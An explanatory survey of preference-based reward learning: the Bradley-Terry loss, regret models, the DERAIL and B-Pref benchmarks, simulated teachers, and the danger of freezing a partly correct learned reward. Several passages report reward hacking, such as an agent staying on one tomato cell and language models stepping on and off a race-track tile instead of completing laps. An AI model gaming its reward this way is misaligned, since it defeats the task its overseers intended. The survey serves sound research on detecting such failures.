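# Benchmark environments for preference-based reward learning and the risk of freezing a partly correct reward too early

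## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning trains an artificial agent when nobody can write down a formula for what it should do. A person watches two short examples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After several hundred choices, an algorithm fits a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, so that the examples people picked score higher. A second algorithm then trains the agent to maximise its total score. The scores can be accurate for the behaviour people have compared but wrong for what the agent does later. Researchers study this known weakness in small artificial tasks whose correct reward they already know, so they can see what happens when the reward function is fixed too early.

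### A small navigation task

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery van on a grid of ten by ten cells. The *state* is the van's cell. At each step the van takes one of four *actions*, moving north, south, east or west. The reward function gives −1 point for moving onto plain road, −2 for moving onto brick, +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. The episode ends when the van reaches the destination or hits a sheep.

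A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every state. A van that follows a policy for one episode produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of its states and actions. A *segment* is any stretch of a trajectory, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over the whole trajectory. If a van starts six moves from its destination and drives straight there over plain road, it gets −1 for each of the first five moves and 50 for the last, a return of 45. With a detour of four extra moves, the return is 41. *Reinforcement learning* finds good policies by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher returns.

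Usually a programmer supplies the rewards as a table of points, called the *ground-truth reward*. In preference-based learning, the agent never sees this table. Instead, an algorithm fits a function, called the *learned reward*, to people's choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over segment A. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

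P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The predicted probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B), since dividing the numerator and denominator by exp R(A) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

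If two segments have returns of 3 and 1, the exponentials of those returns are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the model gives the first segment a probability of 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88, of being preferred. Equal returns give 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives the segment with the higher return 0.99.

Fitting the reward means choosing the one that makes the labels people gave most probable. The usual measure is the *cross-entropy loss*, which adds up −ln P over all the labels, where P is the probability the model gave to the segment the person picked. If the person picks the segment with return 3, the loss for that pair is 0.13; if they pick the other one, it is 2.13. A tie counts half towards each. Each round of fitting raises the return of the preferred segment and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.12 for the expected label and 0.88 for the surprising one, so labels that contradict the current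 reward change it most.

People also misclick, even when one segment is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a label is random, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and prevents a single mistaken label from changing the reward too much. The basic formulation has hardly changed since. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses it, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice.

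A label applies to a whole segment, but the reward function assigns a number to each step. If a person prefers a clip in which the van passes a coin and then turns towards the destination, the loss is the same whether the reward function credits the coin or the turn. Only other comparisons, in which one occurs without the other, can help determine which to credit.

### What comparisons leave open

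Suppose the two segments above are each four steps long. Adding 1 to the reward of every state raises the returns from 3 and 1 to 7 and 5. The difference is still 2, so the predicted probability is still 0.88. In general, adding a constant c to every reward raises each return by c times the segment's length, so the additions cancel in the difference when the lengths are equal. If the first segment instead has two steps and the second has six, adding 1 to every reward changes the returns from 3 and 1 to 5 and 7, and the predicted probability drops from 0.88 to 0.12.

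People nearly always compare clips of equal length, so their labels carry no information about the constant. Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards to an average of zero. The shift is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because it changes every trajectory's total by the same amount, but it can be very harmful when the agent's actions can end the episode. Knox and colleagues describe a grid where the agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, even though both rewards fit a set of equal-length comparisons equally well.

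Experimenters get round this in several ways, mostly by supplying the missing information by hand. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) forces all rewards to be negative in a landing task, where the end of an episode usually means success. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes and replaced early endings, such as when a simulated robot fell over, with a penalty the agent had to learn. The software library `imitation` by default blocks preference learning on tasks whose episodes vary in length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, pad finished episodes with extra zero-reward steps. Shifting the reward by a constant then changes only the steps before the end, so comparisons that include the padding give information about the constant. Even so, they warn that the learned reward often keeps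 an arbitrary bias towards ending the episode or avoiding the end.

Even when labels are perfectly consistent, a learned reward can agree with all of them and still lead to the wrong policy. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that pays 11 or −10 with even odds. The agent should take the gamble, which is worth 0.5 on average. A labeller who always picks the higher sum will rank the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss. If the prize were 9, the gamble would lose 0.5 on average, but the labeller would give the same ranking, so no number of such labels can distinguish the two cases. Noise helps here because, if people choose the better segment only some of the time, how often they choose it carries information about how much better it is.

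### Summed reward or regret

The model described so far is based on the assumption that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues think this is wrong. Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for each step it drives. In one clip it drives two steps towards its destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred, though most viewers would surely pick the first. The alternative is that people judge by *regret*, which is how far behaviour falls short of the best available. In a deterministic environment, a segment's regret is the best return possible from its first state, minus the sum of the segment's rewards and the best return possible from its last state. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the van wastes two steps and needs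 two more to undo them. If negative regret replaces summed reward, the same formula gives the first clip a probability of 0.98.

The human evidence modestly favours the regret model. After 50 people had learned the point values of the delivery task, they gave 1,812 labels; the average loss was 0.57 under the regret model, 0.62 under summed reward and 0.69 for pure guessing. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed that the way people judge is not fixed. They moved people's labels towards either model by displaying the relevant quantity beside each clip, or by teaching people to calculate it. Christiano and colleagues had told their raters to judge only what they saw in the clip, which presumably pushed them towards summed reward.

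If labels follow regret but the algorithm assumes summed reward, it learns an estimate of how far each action falls short of the best one. According to the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues, this mismatch does limited harm, because an exact version of that function, used as a reward, has the same best policies as the ground-truth reward. The problems come from errors in the estimate. The choice between regret and summed reward still matters when writing a program to imitate human labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts the finding about regret and compares whole trajectories rather than segments. The two models agree on whole trajectories if these share a starting state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between the two, notes that most work uses summed reward on segments.

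### Online and offline learning

A reward function that fits some labels is only half of the method, because someone has to decide which behaviour people get to compare. Christiano and colleagues introduced the loop that most later work follows:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts out segments of one to two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. It prefers pairs on which several separately trained copies of the learned reward disagree.
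3. The program refits the learned reward to the labels collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise its return under the learned reward, and the agent goes back to step 1.

In their system these steps ran in parallel. On the simulated robots, a quarter of the labels were collected at the start, for the behavior of an untrained agent. The rate of questions then fell gradually, reaching half its initial level after two million frames. This schedule is a compromise, because the agent needs a usable reward early on but later reaches states that the early labels didn't cover. With 700 human labels per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the ground-truth reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still uses this loop. A simulated robot arm attempts a task, a vision-language model gives feedback in place of a person, and the program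 alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy.

This is *online* preference learning, in which people label behaviour the agent produces as it trains. In *offline* preference learning, the behaviour comes from a fixed dataset. Yang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which an algorithm fits the reward to labelled pairs from the dataset, then trains a policy on the same dataset without further contact with the environment. Nobody has to label behaviour during training, but if the policy comes to favour behaviour that is rare in the data, there are no new labels to correct the reward there.

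Christiano and colleagues tested how much later labels helped by collecting all the labels at the start of training, and the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. They attribute the poor results to early labels capturing only part of the true reward, because the states an agent visits change as it learns. They call this condition offline, but it was only partly offline, since the agent kept playing and reaching new states after the labelling stopped.

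### Known rewards and freezing

The Pong result is easy to interpret because Pong has a score. The tasks preference learning is meant for have no such score, so a researcher can only watch the agent and form an opinion. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated movement and manipulation tasks, give two reasons to work with a known reward instead. First, a program can compute labels from the reward immediately, with human-like errors if desired, so experiments need not wait for people. Second, researchers can measure the finished agent's ground-truth return, which Lee, Smith and colleagues report as a fraction of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves when given the ground-truth reward. The ground-truth reward is used only for labelling and scoring, and the learner never sees it.

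When the true reward is known, researchers can also compare the learned reward with it directly. Yang and colleagues plotted the two against each other for a simulated walking robot and found that the learned values bunched in the middle of the range. A policy chosen with the learned values earned much less reward than one chosen with the true values. The known reward is a limited standard when people give the labels. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels led to better scores than labels computed from the reward, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had asked raters to prefer a robot that stood upright, and this instruction was more useful than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

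*Freezing* the reward means no longer updating the learned reward while the agent keeps training on it. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, froze the reward in their online experiments after a set number of trajectories, then kept training the agent until its policy settled. With human labels, freezing early reduced performance in two tasks. In offline learning, the reward is frozen before the agent starts training. It is reasonable to freeze at some point, because labelling takes human time and a reward that keeps changing makes reinforcement learning less stable.

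Freezing a learned reward is dangerous when it is only partly correct, meaning that it ranks the behaviour seen so far well but goes wrong when the agent optimises it further. The agent's return under the learned reward can then keep rising while its ground-truth return falls, and an experimenter without the ground-truth reward sees only the rise.

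## Grid worlds and other small tasks that isolate one failure

When an agent trained on a learned reward does badly on a simulated robot, the cause could be uninformative labels, a poorly fitted reward, a weak reinforcement learning algorithm or a bug in the code. The agent's score alone is not enough to identify which. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) proposed also testing on very small tasks, each designed so that one particular weakness lowers the score. Their suite is for algorithms that learn from preference labels or from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. They compare it to unit testing in software, where programmers check single functions because such checks are fast and reliable and locate the fault.

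The suite has three design criteria. *Isolation* means that each task tests one ability, or the absence of one known flaw. *Parsimony* means that each task is as simple as possible, so that most algorithms can run on it and researchers can repeat runs often enough to average out chance. *Coverage* means that the suite tests many different abilities, so that an algorithm that passes every task is likely to do well elsewhere.

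Freire and colleagues ran six algorithms on the suite. One was the preference-based method of Christiano and colleagues, with a program labelling trajectories by their ground-truth reward. The other five learn from demonstrations:

- Behavioural cloning copies the expert's action in each state.
- Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning look for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour.
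- GAIL and AIRL train a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and reward the agent for fooling it.

Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps with each of 15 random seeds. Returns were rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Most settings stayed at their defaults, so a low score can come from a poor setting as well as a flaw in the method.

### A gamble and an early exit

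RiskyPath has four states. The agent starts in state 0 and can take a safe path through state 1 to the goal, state 2, or a shortcut that leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. States 0 and 1 give a reward of 0, the goal gives 1 and state 3 gives −100. Counting only the reward on arrival, the safe path gives 1 and the shortcut has an expected reward of 0.5(1) + 0.5(−100) = −49.5. The agent cannot leave state 2 or state 3, so it collects that state's reward at every remaining step. The agent acts five times, and the rewards of the states it acts in add up to 3 on the safe path, 4 if the shortcut leads to the goal and −400 if it leads to state 3.

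RiskyPath tests whether an algorithm accounts for chance. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to exp R, where R is the trajectory's return. A lucky gamble with a return of 4 is then exp(4 − 3), or about 2.7, times as likely as the safe path with a return of 3, as if the expert could choose how the gamble turns out. This algorithm did badly on RiskyPath, while the causal version, which treats chance correctly, did well. Freire and colleagues think the other algorithms avoided the problem because they use single actions in single states rather than whole trajectories.

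EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− have the same three states and differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 whatever it does. From state 1 it can go back to state 0 or on to state 2, which ends the episode. If it never goes to state 2, the episode lasts ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every step gives +1, so the best policy alternates between states 0 and 1 for a return of 10. In EarlyTerm− every step gives −1, so the best policy ends the episode after two steps for a return of −2.

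These two tasks expose *termination bias*, a tendency to end episodes early or prolong them regardless of the task. It arises because many programs assign a value of zero to the end of an episode. If the learned reward is positive everywhere else, continuing looks better than stopping, and if it is negative, stopping looks better. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and did worse than random on EarlyTerm+. All three are supposed to be the same algorithm, but they can differ in how they turn the classifier's output into a reward. A reward of −ln(1 − D) is never negative and one of ln D is never positive, where D is the probability that the behaviour came from the expert.

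On a larger benchmark, this bias can be mistaken for skill. According to the imitation library's documentation, episodes usually end on success, as when a car reaches the top of a hill, or on failure, as when a balanced pole falls over. An algorithm that prolongs every episode will therefore seem to have learned to balance the pole. The seals package, which contains the DERAIL tasks, also has versions of popular robot benchmarks that remove such clues, including the episode boundaries.

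Preference learning failed differently on the EarlyTerm tasks, where some seeds matched the expert and others did no better than a random policy. The program compared segments of equal length, which all have the same return in these tasks, so the labels contained no information. The learned reward kept its random starting values, and whether the agent stayed or left depended on chance. This is the simplest example of how equal-length comparisons fail to determine a constant added to the reward.

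### Noise, rare rewards and unfamiliar states

NoisyObs tests whether a learning algorithm can pick out the relevant parts of an observation. The agent starts in a corner of a five-by-five grid and has 15 steps per episode. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the centre cell and 0 for each step elsewhere. It observes 22 numbers: its two coordinates and 20 values of random noise. When labels are limited, some of the noise values will happen to be higher in the preferred trajectories, and a flexible reward function can fit them. Behavioural cloning performed almost as well as the expert, and one of the three GAIL implementations did much worse than the other two.

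The Branching task makes the reward hard to find. The agent faces ten choices in a row with two options each, and a wrong choice leads to a dead end. The last state on the correct path gives a reward of 1, and the other 20 states give 0. A random policy finds the path with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. Two trajectories with the same return are a tie, so a comparison is informative only if exactly one of them reaches the end of the path. With a random policy, that happens in about 1 in 512 comparisons. Algorithms that learn from demonstrations see the path from the start and tended to do well. Preference learning did worse. According to Freire and colleagues, the agent needs to reach the end several times before the learned reward changes much. Preference learning scored higher with changes that made the agent explore more.

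On InitShift, only preference learning succeeded. The states form a small tree. State 0 leads to states 1 and 2, state 1 leads to states 3 and 4, and state 2 leads to states 5 and 6. The rewards are +1 in state 3, −1 in states 4 and 5, +2 in state 6 and 0 elsewhere. The expert starts in state 0 and always goes to state 6, taking the second option both times. The learner starts in state 1, which the expert never visits, and should take the first option to reach state 3. Algorithms that had learned to reward the expert's actions took the second option and did worse than random. Algorithms that learned rewards for states alone scored close to a random policy because the demonstrations never include states 3 and 4. Preference learning succeeded because the learner visits both states during training, and a single comparison between them is enough.

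ProcGoal tests whether an algorithm copes with states it has never seen. The agent starts at a random position on a large grid, with a goal exactly ten moves away. Its reward at each of the episode's 30 steps is minus the remaining distance to the goal. The default settings give 20,201 starting positions with 40 possible goals each, or about 808,000 combinations. Training for 500,000 steps allows about 16,700 episodes, so the agent sees at most about 2% of the combinations. Behavioural cloning matched the expert, and most other algorithms got reasonable but lower scores that varied a lot between seeds.

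The suite also has three tasks without a grid or a graph of states, in which the agent traces a parabola, sorts four numbers, or decides which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum. In the last task, the reward depends on the agent's answer, so algorithms that learned a reward based only on the state (the list) did badly. But in the sorting task, preference learning with a state-only reward beat most other algorithms. No algorithm that learned from people's data did well on every task.

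### A delivery task with human labellers

The labels in DERAIL come from a program that follows a formula its programmer chose, while Knox and colleagues designed their delivery grid for human labelers. Besides the road surfaces, the destination and the sheep, the grid has coins that add 1 to the road's reward and roadblocks that subtract 1. A coin on plain road raises the reward from −1 to 0, and a roadblock on brick lowers it from −2 to −3. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them. If a coin were worth more than the road penalty, the van could gain by driving back and forth over it forever, but with these values it can at best break even. From every cell, the route with the highest return reaches the destination.

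The experimenters taught people the ground-truth reward as amounts of money and let them drive the van on practice maps that each introduced one or two rules. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments, choosing one segment or answering "same" or "can't tell". Bad driving is easy to spot on the grid, but the best route is hard to work out from most cells, as in many real tasks.

With this set-up, researchers can use human labels to check whether the formula they assume for people's choices is correct. Knox and colleagues first tested two formulas, summed reward and regret, on 100 variants of the delivery task, using each formula both to simulate labels and to learn from them. Regret led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size. This result shows how informative the labels would be if people followed each formula exactly, but not whether they do. In the human labels,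 among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which regret predicts and summed reward does not.

The experimenters also tested the rewards learned from the human labels. With about 180 labels or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 labels, regret succeeded more often, even though the experimenters had collected a second set of pairs solely to help summed reward. Without that set, summed reward had done worse than a random policy. Termination bias appeared in this study too. In grid worlds where episodes can end early, summed reward failed badly with both human and simulated labels until the experimenters corrected for the missing constant.

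Knox and colleagues removed labellers who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The results therefore apply to people who are more attentive than many labellers and who know the point values. Labellers for a deployed preference-learning system would rarely know those values.

### Rewards learned in recent grid worlds

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still use grids to find out how a learned reward goes wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a grid where an agent waters tomatoes. The ground-truth reward counts each tomato only the first time the agent enters its cell. After 1,800 preference labels, many of which favoured the trajectory that visited more tomato cells, the learned reward counted every entry into a tomato cell. The best policy under that reward is to stay in a single tomato cell and collect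 the reward repeatedly. As more labels were added, the agent's ground-truth return fell after some rounds of labelling and recovered after others.

In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues show that when a learner mistakes regret-based labels for summed reward, the harm from such errors depends on the highest total reward along any loop, a segment that starts and ends in the same state. If that total is above zero, the agent can raise its return by repeating the loop until the episode ends, so a small error in one cell can outweigh the correct rewards in all the others.

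In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) learned rewards in three grids (cliff, sparse and trap) from several kinds of simulated feedback. They drew the preference labels from ten-step segments of an agent moving at random. Preference labels alone could produce a high reward in cells that the agent often crossed on its way elsewhere. Ratings of single segments identified the goal but gave little information about other cells, and demonstrations determined the reward only along the expert's route. Combining these with signals to stop the agent gave the best results overall but used more feedback. When the total amount of feedback was equal, a single well-chosen kind often beat a mixture on the grids.

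The grids were small enough to measure the distance between the learned and ground-truth rewards exactly, which was not attempted on the larger tasks. In the sparse grid, the learned reward closest to the ground truth led to a return of only 82, on a scale where 100 is near-optimal. Another reward was almost as close but led to a return of 100, a difference that measuring distance alone would not have revealed.

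Other recent designs include an obvious mistake the agent can make. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) uses a seven-by-seven grid where the straight line from the start to a +200 goal passes through two cells worth −200, either of which ends the episode. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses a box-moving grid where one cell gives a false reward of +5 each time the agent presses it, but pressing it moves the box away from where it should go. The agent can also raise its return by moving the box the right way, so its choice shows whether it is exploiting the false reward.

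### Whether grid worlds are too simple

The main objection to all of these tasks is that they leave out what makes real tasks hard. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) warns that solutions found in small hand-made environments may not carry over to others, and calls this "safety by overfitting". *TanksWorld* (2020) describes the best-known set of safety grid worlds as minimal examples, useful for illustration. A more basic objection is that a person can often work out what an agent will do on a four-state task without running it, so the experiment may teach nothing new.

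*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents the set of tasks that *TanksWorld* criticises. The grids are at most ten by ten cells, and each task has two reward functions, one that the agent sees and a hidden one that is in effect the ground-truth reward. Leike and colleagues defend the simplicity as a minimal safety check, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a world is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated one. They also concede that a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. DERAIL's coverage criterion is more ambitious, because under it a pass on every task is a reason for confidence about general-purpose tasks. Freire and colleagues ran their algorithms only on the suite itself, so that confidence is still untested.

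Small tasks can produce surprising results. A reader of GAIL's description would not predict that two implementations would prolong every episode and a third would cut it short. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the 2017 grids to language models as text. On a circular race track, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. In a grid with a tile that may switch the agent off, the reasoning version of Qwen3 got the best ground-truth score because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it. A researcher who saw only the score would have concluded that the model accepted being switched off. The rewards in these grids were written by hand, so the results support using small tasks in general but provide little evidence about preference learning.

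The objection is stronger when applied to the feedback. Leike and colleagues left reward learning out of their set because they found it hard to express as a grid world. A method that relies on detailed explanations from people, or on broad knowledge of the world, can make little use of either in a five-by-five grid and may fail there for reasons that would not matter elsewhere. The delivery task partly answers the objection by using real people, but they can still express only which of two short drives they prefer.

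Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife keeps the grid but makes the environment more complex. A program generates new levels, and patterns of living cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so the agent's actions can have distant effects that nobody planned. SafeLife still runs at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. However, it makes isolating one failure harder, because an agent that destroys a pattern may have planned badly, failed to foresee how the pattern would change, or had no reason in its reward to leave the pattern alone.

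## Control tasks and simulated human teachers

In a small grid world, a researcher can list every state, and the labels may cover most of them. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so its learned reward has to score states that nobody has compared. Researchers study this problem in *control tasks*, physics simulations where the agent sets forces or speeds at each step. The ground-truth reward in these tasks is a formula instead of a table of points.

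### Four tasks and their reward formulas

Bewley and Lecue used four control tasks. Freezing the reward early reduced performance in two of them, FoodLava and LunarLander. All episodes within a task have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward does not change which policy is best.

*Pendulum* is a standard task from the software library Gym. A rod swings from a motorised joint, and the agent applies a torque u to swing the rod upright and keep it there until the episode ends after 200 steps. The rod starts in a random position. The state consists of the cosine and sine of θ, the rod's angle from upright, and its angular velocity ω. The reward at each step is

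−(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

Bewley and Lecue omit the formula's minus sign, which must be a slip. θ is zero when the rod is upright, so the printed version would reward the agent for letting the rod hang down and spin, yet the agents that scored well in their experiments balanced it. With the minus sign, the reward per step is 0 for a motionless upright rod and −π², or about −9.9, for a rod hanging straight down, which adds up to about −1,970 over an episode.

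*LunarLander*, also from Gym, starts a small craft above a landing pad on uneven ground and gives the agent 300 steps to land it gently. The agent controls a main engine and a side engine. The state has eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, angular velocity, and two indicators of whether each leg touches the ground. The reward depends on a score S:

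S = −100 × (distance from pad + speed + |tilt|) + 10 × (number of legs touching the ground)

The reward at each step is the change in S since the previous step. The agent also gets +100 once for a successful landing, or −100 for a crash or for drifting out of bounds. The changes in S add up to the final S minus the first, because the intermediate values cancel. For an upright craft that begins 1 unit from the pad at a speed of 0.5, S starts at −150. If the craft comes to rest on the pad with both legs down, S ends at 20, so the return is 170 plus the landing bonus, or 270.

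A learned reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot reproduce this formula exactly, because a change in S also depends on the previous state. The difference between a landing and a crash is even harder to learn, because it comes from a calculation of forces inside the physics simulation, which the Gym code does not document.

Bewley and Lecue wrote the other two tasks themselves. *FoodLava* is a square maze, ten units wide, with two walls. The state is the agent's position (x, y), and its actions are a horizontal and a vertical velocity. The agent starts at a random point. In each of the 200 steps, it gets +1 if x ≥ 8 and y ≥ 8 (the food, 4% of the maze), −1 if x ≤ 3 (the lava, 30%) and 0 elsewhere. An agent that takes 10 steps to leave the lava and 40 to cross the maze, then stays in the food, has a return of 150 − 10 = 140.

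In *RoboCar*, a four-wheeled car has 200 steps to reach a goal without hitting four obstacles. The obstacles never move, but the goal is in a new place in each episode. The agent sets the throttle and the steering angle. The state has nine numbers: the car's position (two numbers), the cosine and sine of its orientation, its velocity (two numbers), the distance d to the goal, the bearing of the goal, and an indicator c that is 1 when the car touches an obstacle. The reward at each step is

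−0.05d − 0.1c + (1 if d < 2)

A car 10 units from the goal gets −0.5 per step, or −0.6 if it is stuck against an obstacle. At a distance of 1 unit, it gets 0.95.

A program produced the preference labels by comparing the total ground-truth rewards of two whole trajectories. It set the probability that the first was better at 0.9 if its total was higher, 0.1 if it was lower and 0.5 if the totals were equal. Bewley and Lecue allowed 600 labels per task, which they estimate would take a person about an hour. With labels on a fixed set of trajectories, agents trained on the learned reward matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Pendulum and RoboCar and did slightly worse on LunarLander and FoodLava. People sometimes pick the worse trajectory, but the program never did.

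### The B-Pref tasks

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref to test algorithms on labels with human-like errors. In two of its tasks, taken from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated two-legged figure (Walker) or four-legged figure (Quadruped) has to learn to walk. In the other two, taken from Meta-World, a robot arm has to press a button (Button Press) or sweep an object into a target (Sweep Into). The score on the walking tasks is the ground-truth return as a fraction of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves, and the score on the arm tasks is the success rate.

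The agent observes the state of its body directly rather than through camera images. The ground-truth rewards are *dense*, meaning informative at most steps and not only on success. Lee and colleagues chose both features to keep other difficulties out of the results. An agent that sees images must first learn to interpret them, and an agent with rare rewards must first find one, so a low score could reflect either problem instead of a badly learned reward.

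An algorithm can score much lower when it observes images instead of the body state. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested one algorithm, PEBBLE, with both kinds of input. With 500 error-free labels on Walker, PEBBLE scored 0.74 from the body state and 0.11 from images. On a running task called Cheetah, the scores were 0.86 and 0.02.

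### How the simulated teacher labels a pair

B-Pref's simulated teacher is a short program with five settings. It takes two segments of equal length, A and B, and goes through four steps:

1. **Skipping.** It adds up the ground-truth rewards of each segment. If even the higher return is below a threshold, it gives no label, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
2. **Ties.** If the two returns differ by less than a threshold, it labels the pair a tie.
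3. **Choosing.** Otherwise it picks A with probability exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))), where G is a return that can give less weight to early steps.
4. **Mistakes.** With probability ε, it reverses the choice.

The *rationality* β controls how reliably the program picks the segment with the higher G. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the higher one approaches 1. At β = 1 the formula is the Bradley–Terry model that the learner assumes.

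The discount γ simulates a short-sighted viewer who remembers the end of a clip best. In G, the last reward counts in full, the one before it is multiplied by γ, the one before that by γ², and so on. With γ = 1, all steps count equally. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of B-Pref's 50-step walking segments account for about 65% of the total weight, and the first step counts only 0.6% as much as the last.

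The thresholds for skips and ties depend on the agent's performance, because rewards differ in scale from task to task. Each is 10% of the current agent's average return over a stretch as long as the segment. As the agent improves, the program therefore skips segments it would have accepted earlier and treats larger differences as ties.

Suppose a walking figure starts well in segment A and then stumbles, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. In segment B it starts badly and recovers, with rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The returns are 2.2 and 2.0. Suppose also that the current agent earns 2.4 over four steps on average, which puts the thresholds at 0.24. Lee and colleagues define six teachers, five of which differ from the error-free Oracle in one setting each:

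| Teacher | Setting | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, thresholds 0 | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A with probability 0.55 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | skip threshold 0.24 | A, because 2.2 is above the threshold |
| Equal | tie threshold 0.24 | tie, because the returns differ by 0.2 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B, because G is 1.76 for A and 1.83 for B |

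Early in training, when the agent might earn only 1.0 over four steps, the tie threshold would be 0.1 and the Equal teacher would pick A.

Stoc and Mistake both produce wrong labels, but on different pairs. If the segments had 50 steps and the same average gap of 0.05 per step, the returns would differ by 2.5 and Stoc would pick the better segment with probability 0.92. Its errors therefore fall mostly on close pairs, where they do little harm. Mistake reverses one label in ten, even when the answer is obvious. Labels that contradict the learned reward change it most, so a few reversed labels on obvious pairs can change it a lot.

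Papers describe the teachers differently. Metcalf and colleagues used B-Pref's code, but they describe Skip as discarding a random 10% of pairs and give a tie threshold of 0.5% instead of 10%. Scores for teachers with the same name may therefore not be comparable across papers.

### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues used these teachers to compare two algorithms. One of them, *PrefPPO*, is the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO learns only from behaviour the current policy has just produced, then discards it. This takes a lot of simulation, but it leaves no outdated rewards for the agent to train on when the learned reward changes.

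*PEBBLE*, which Lee and two colleagues had published earlier in 2021, uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them many times. SAC needs less simulation for the same progress, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the learned reward changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each update.

Before asking for any labels, PEBBLE also trains the agent to reach states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first pairs of clips show more varied behaviour. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so its clips look alike and a label on a pair carries little information. The temporary reward for this exploration phase is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and one of its nearest neighbours among the visited states.

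To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO this early phase as well. Both algorithms also queried the teacher on the pairs about which three copies of the learned reward disagreed most. The two algorithms differ mainly in their reinforcement learning method and their reuse of old experience. PEBBLE finished with higher scores in most environments, and its lead was largest on the arm tasks. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc.

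Perfect labels were not always best. On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers led to higher scores than Oracle. Metcalf and colleagues also found that allowing ties helped on Walker, where PEBBLE with 200 labels scored 0.67 with Equal and 0.52 with Oracle. This is probably because Oracle labels one segment as better even when the two are almost identical. Fitting then pushes their learned returns apart, although the true difference is negligible.

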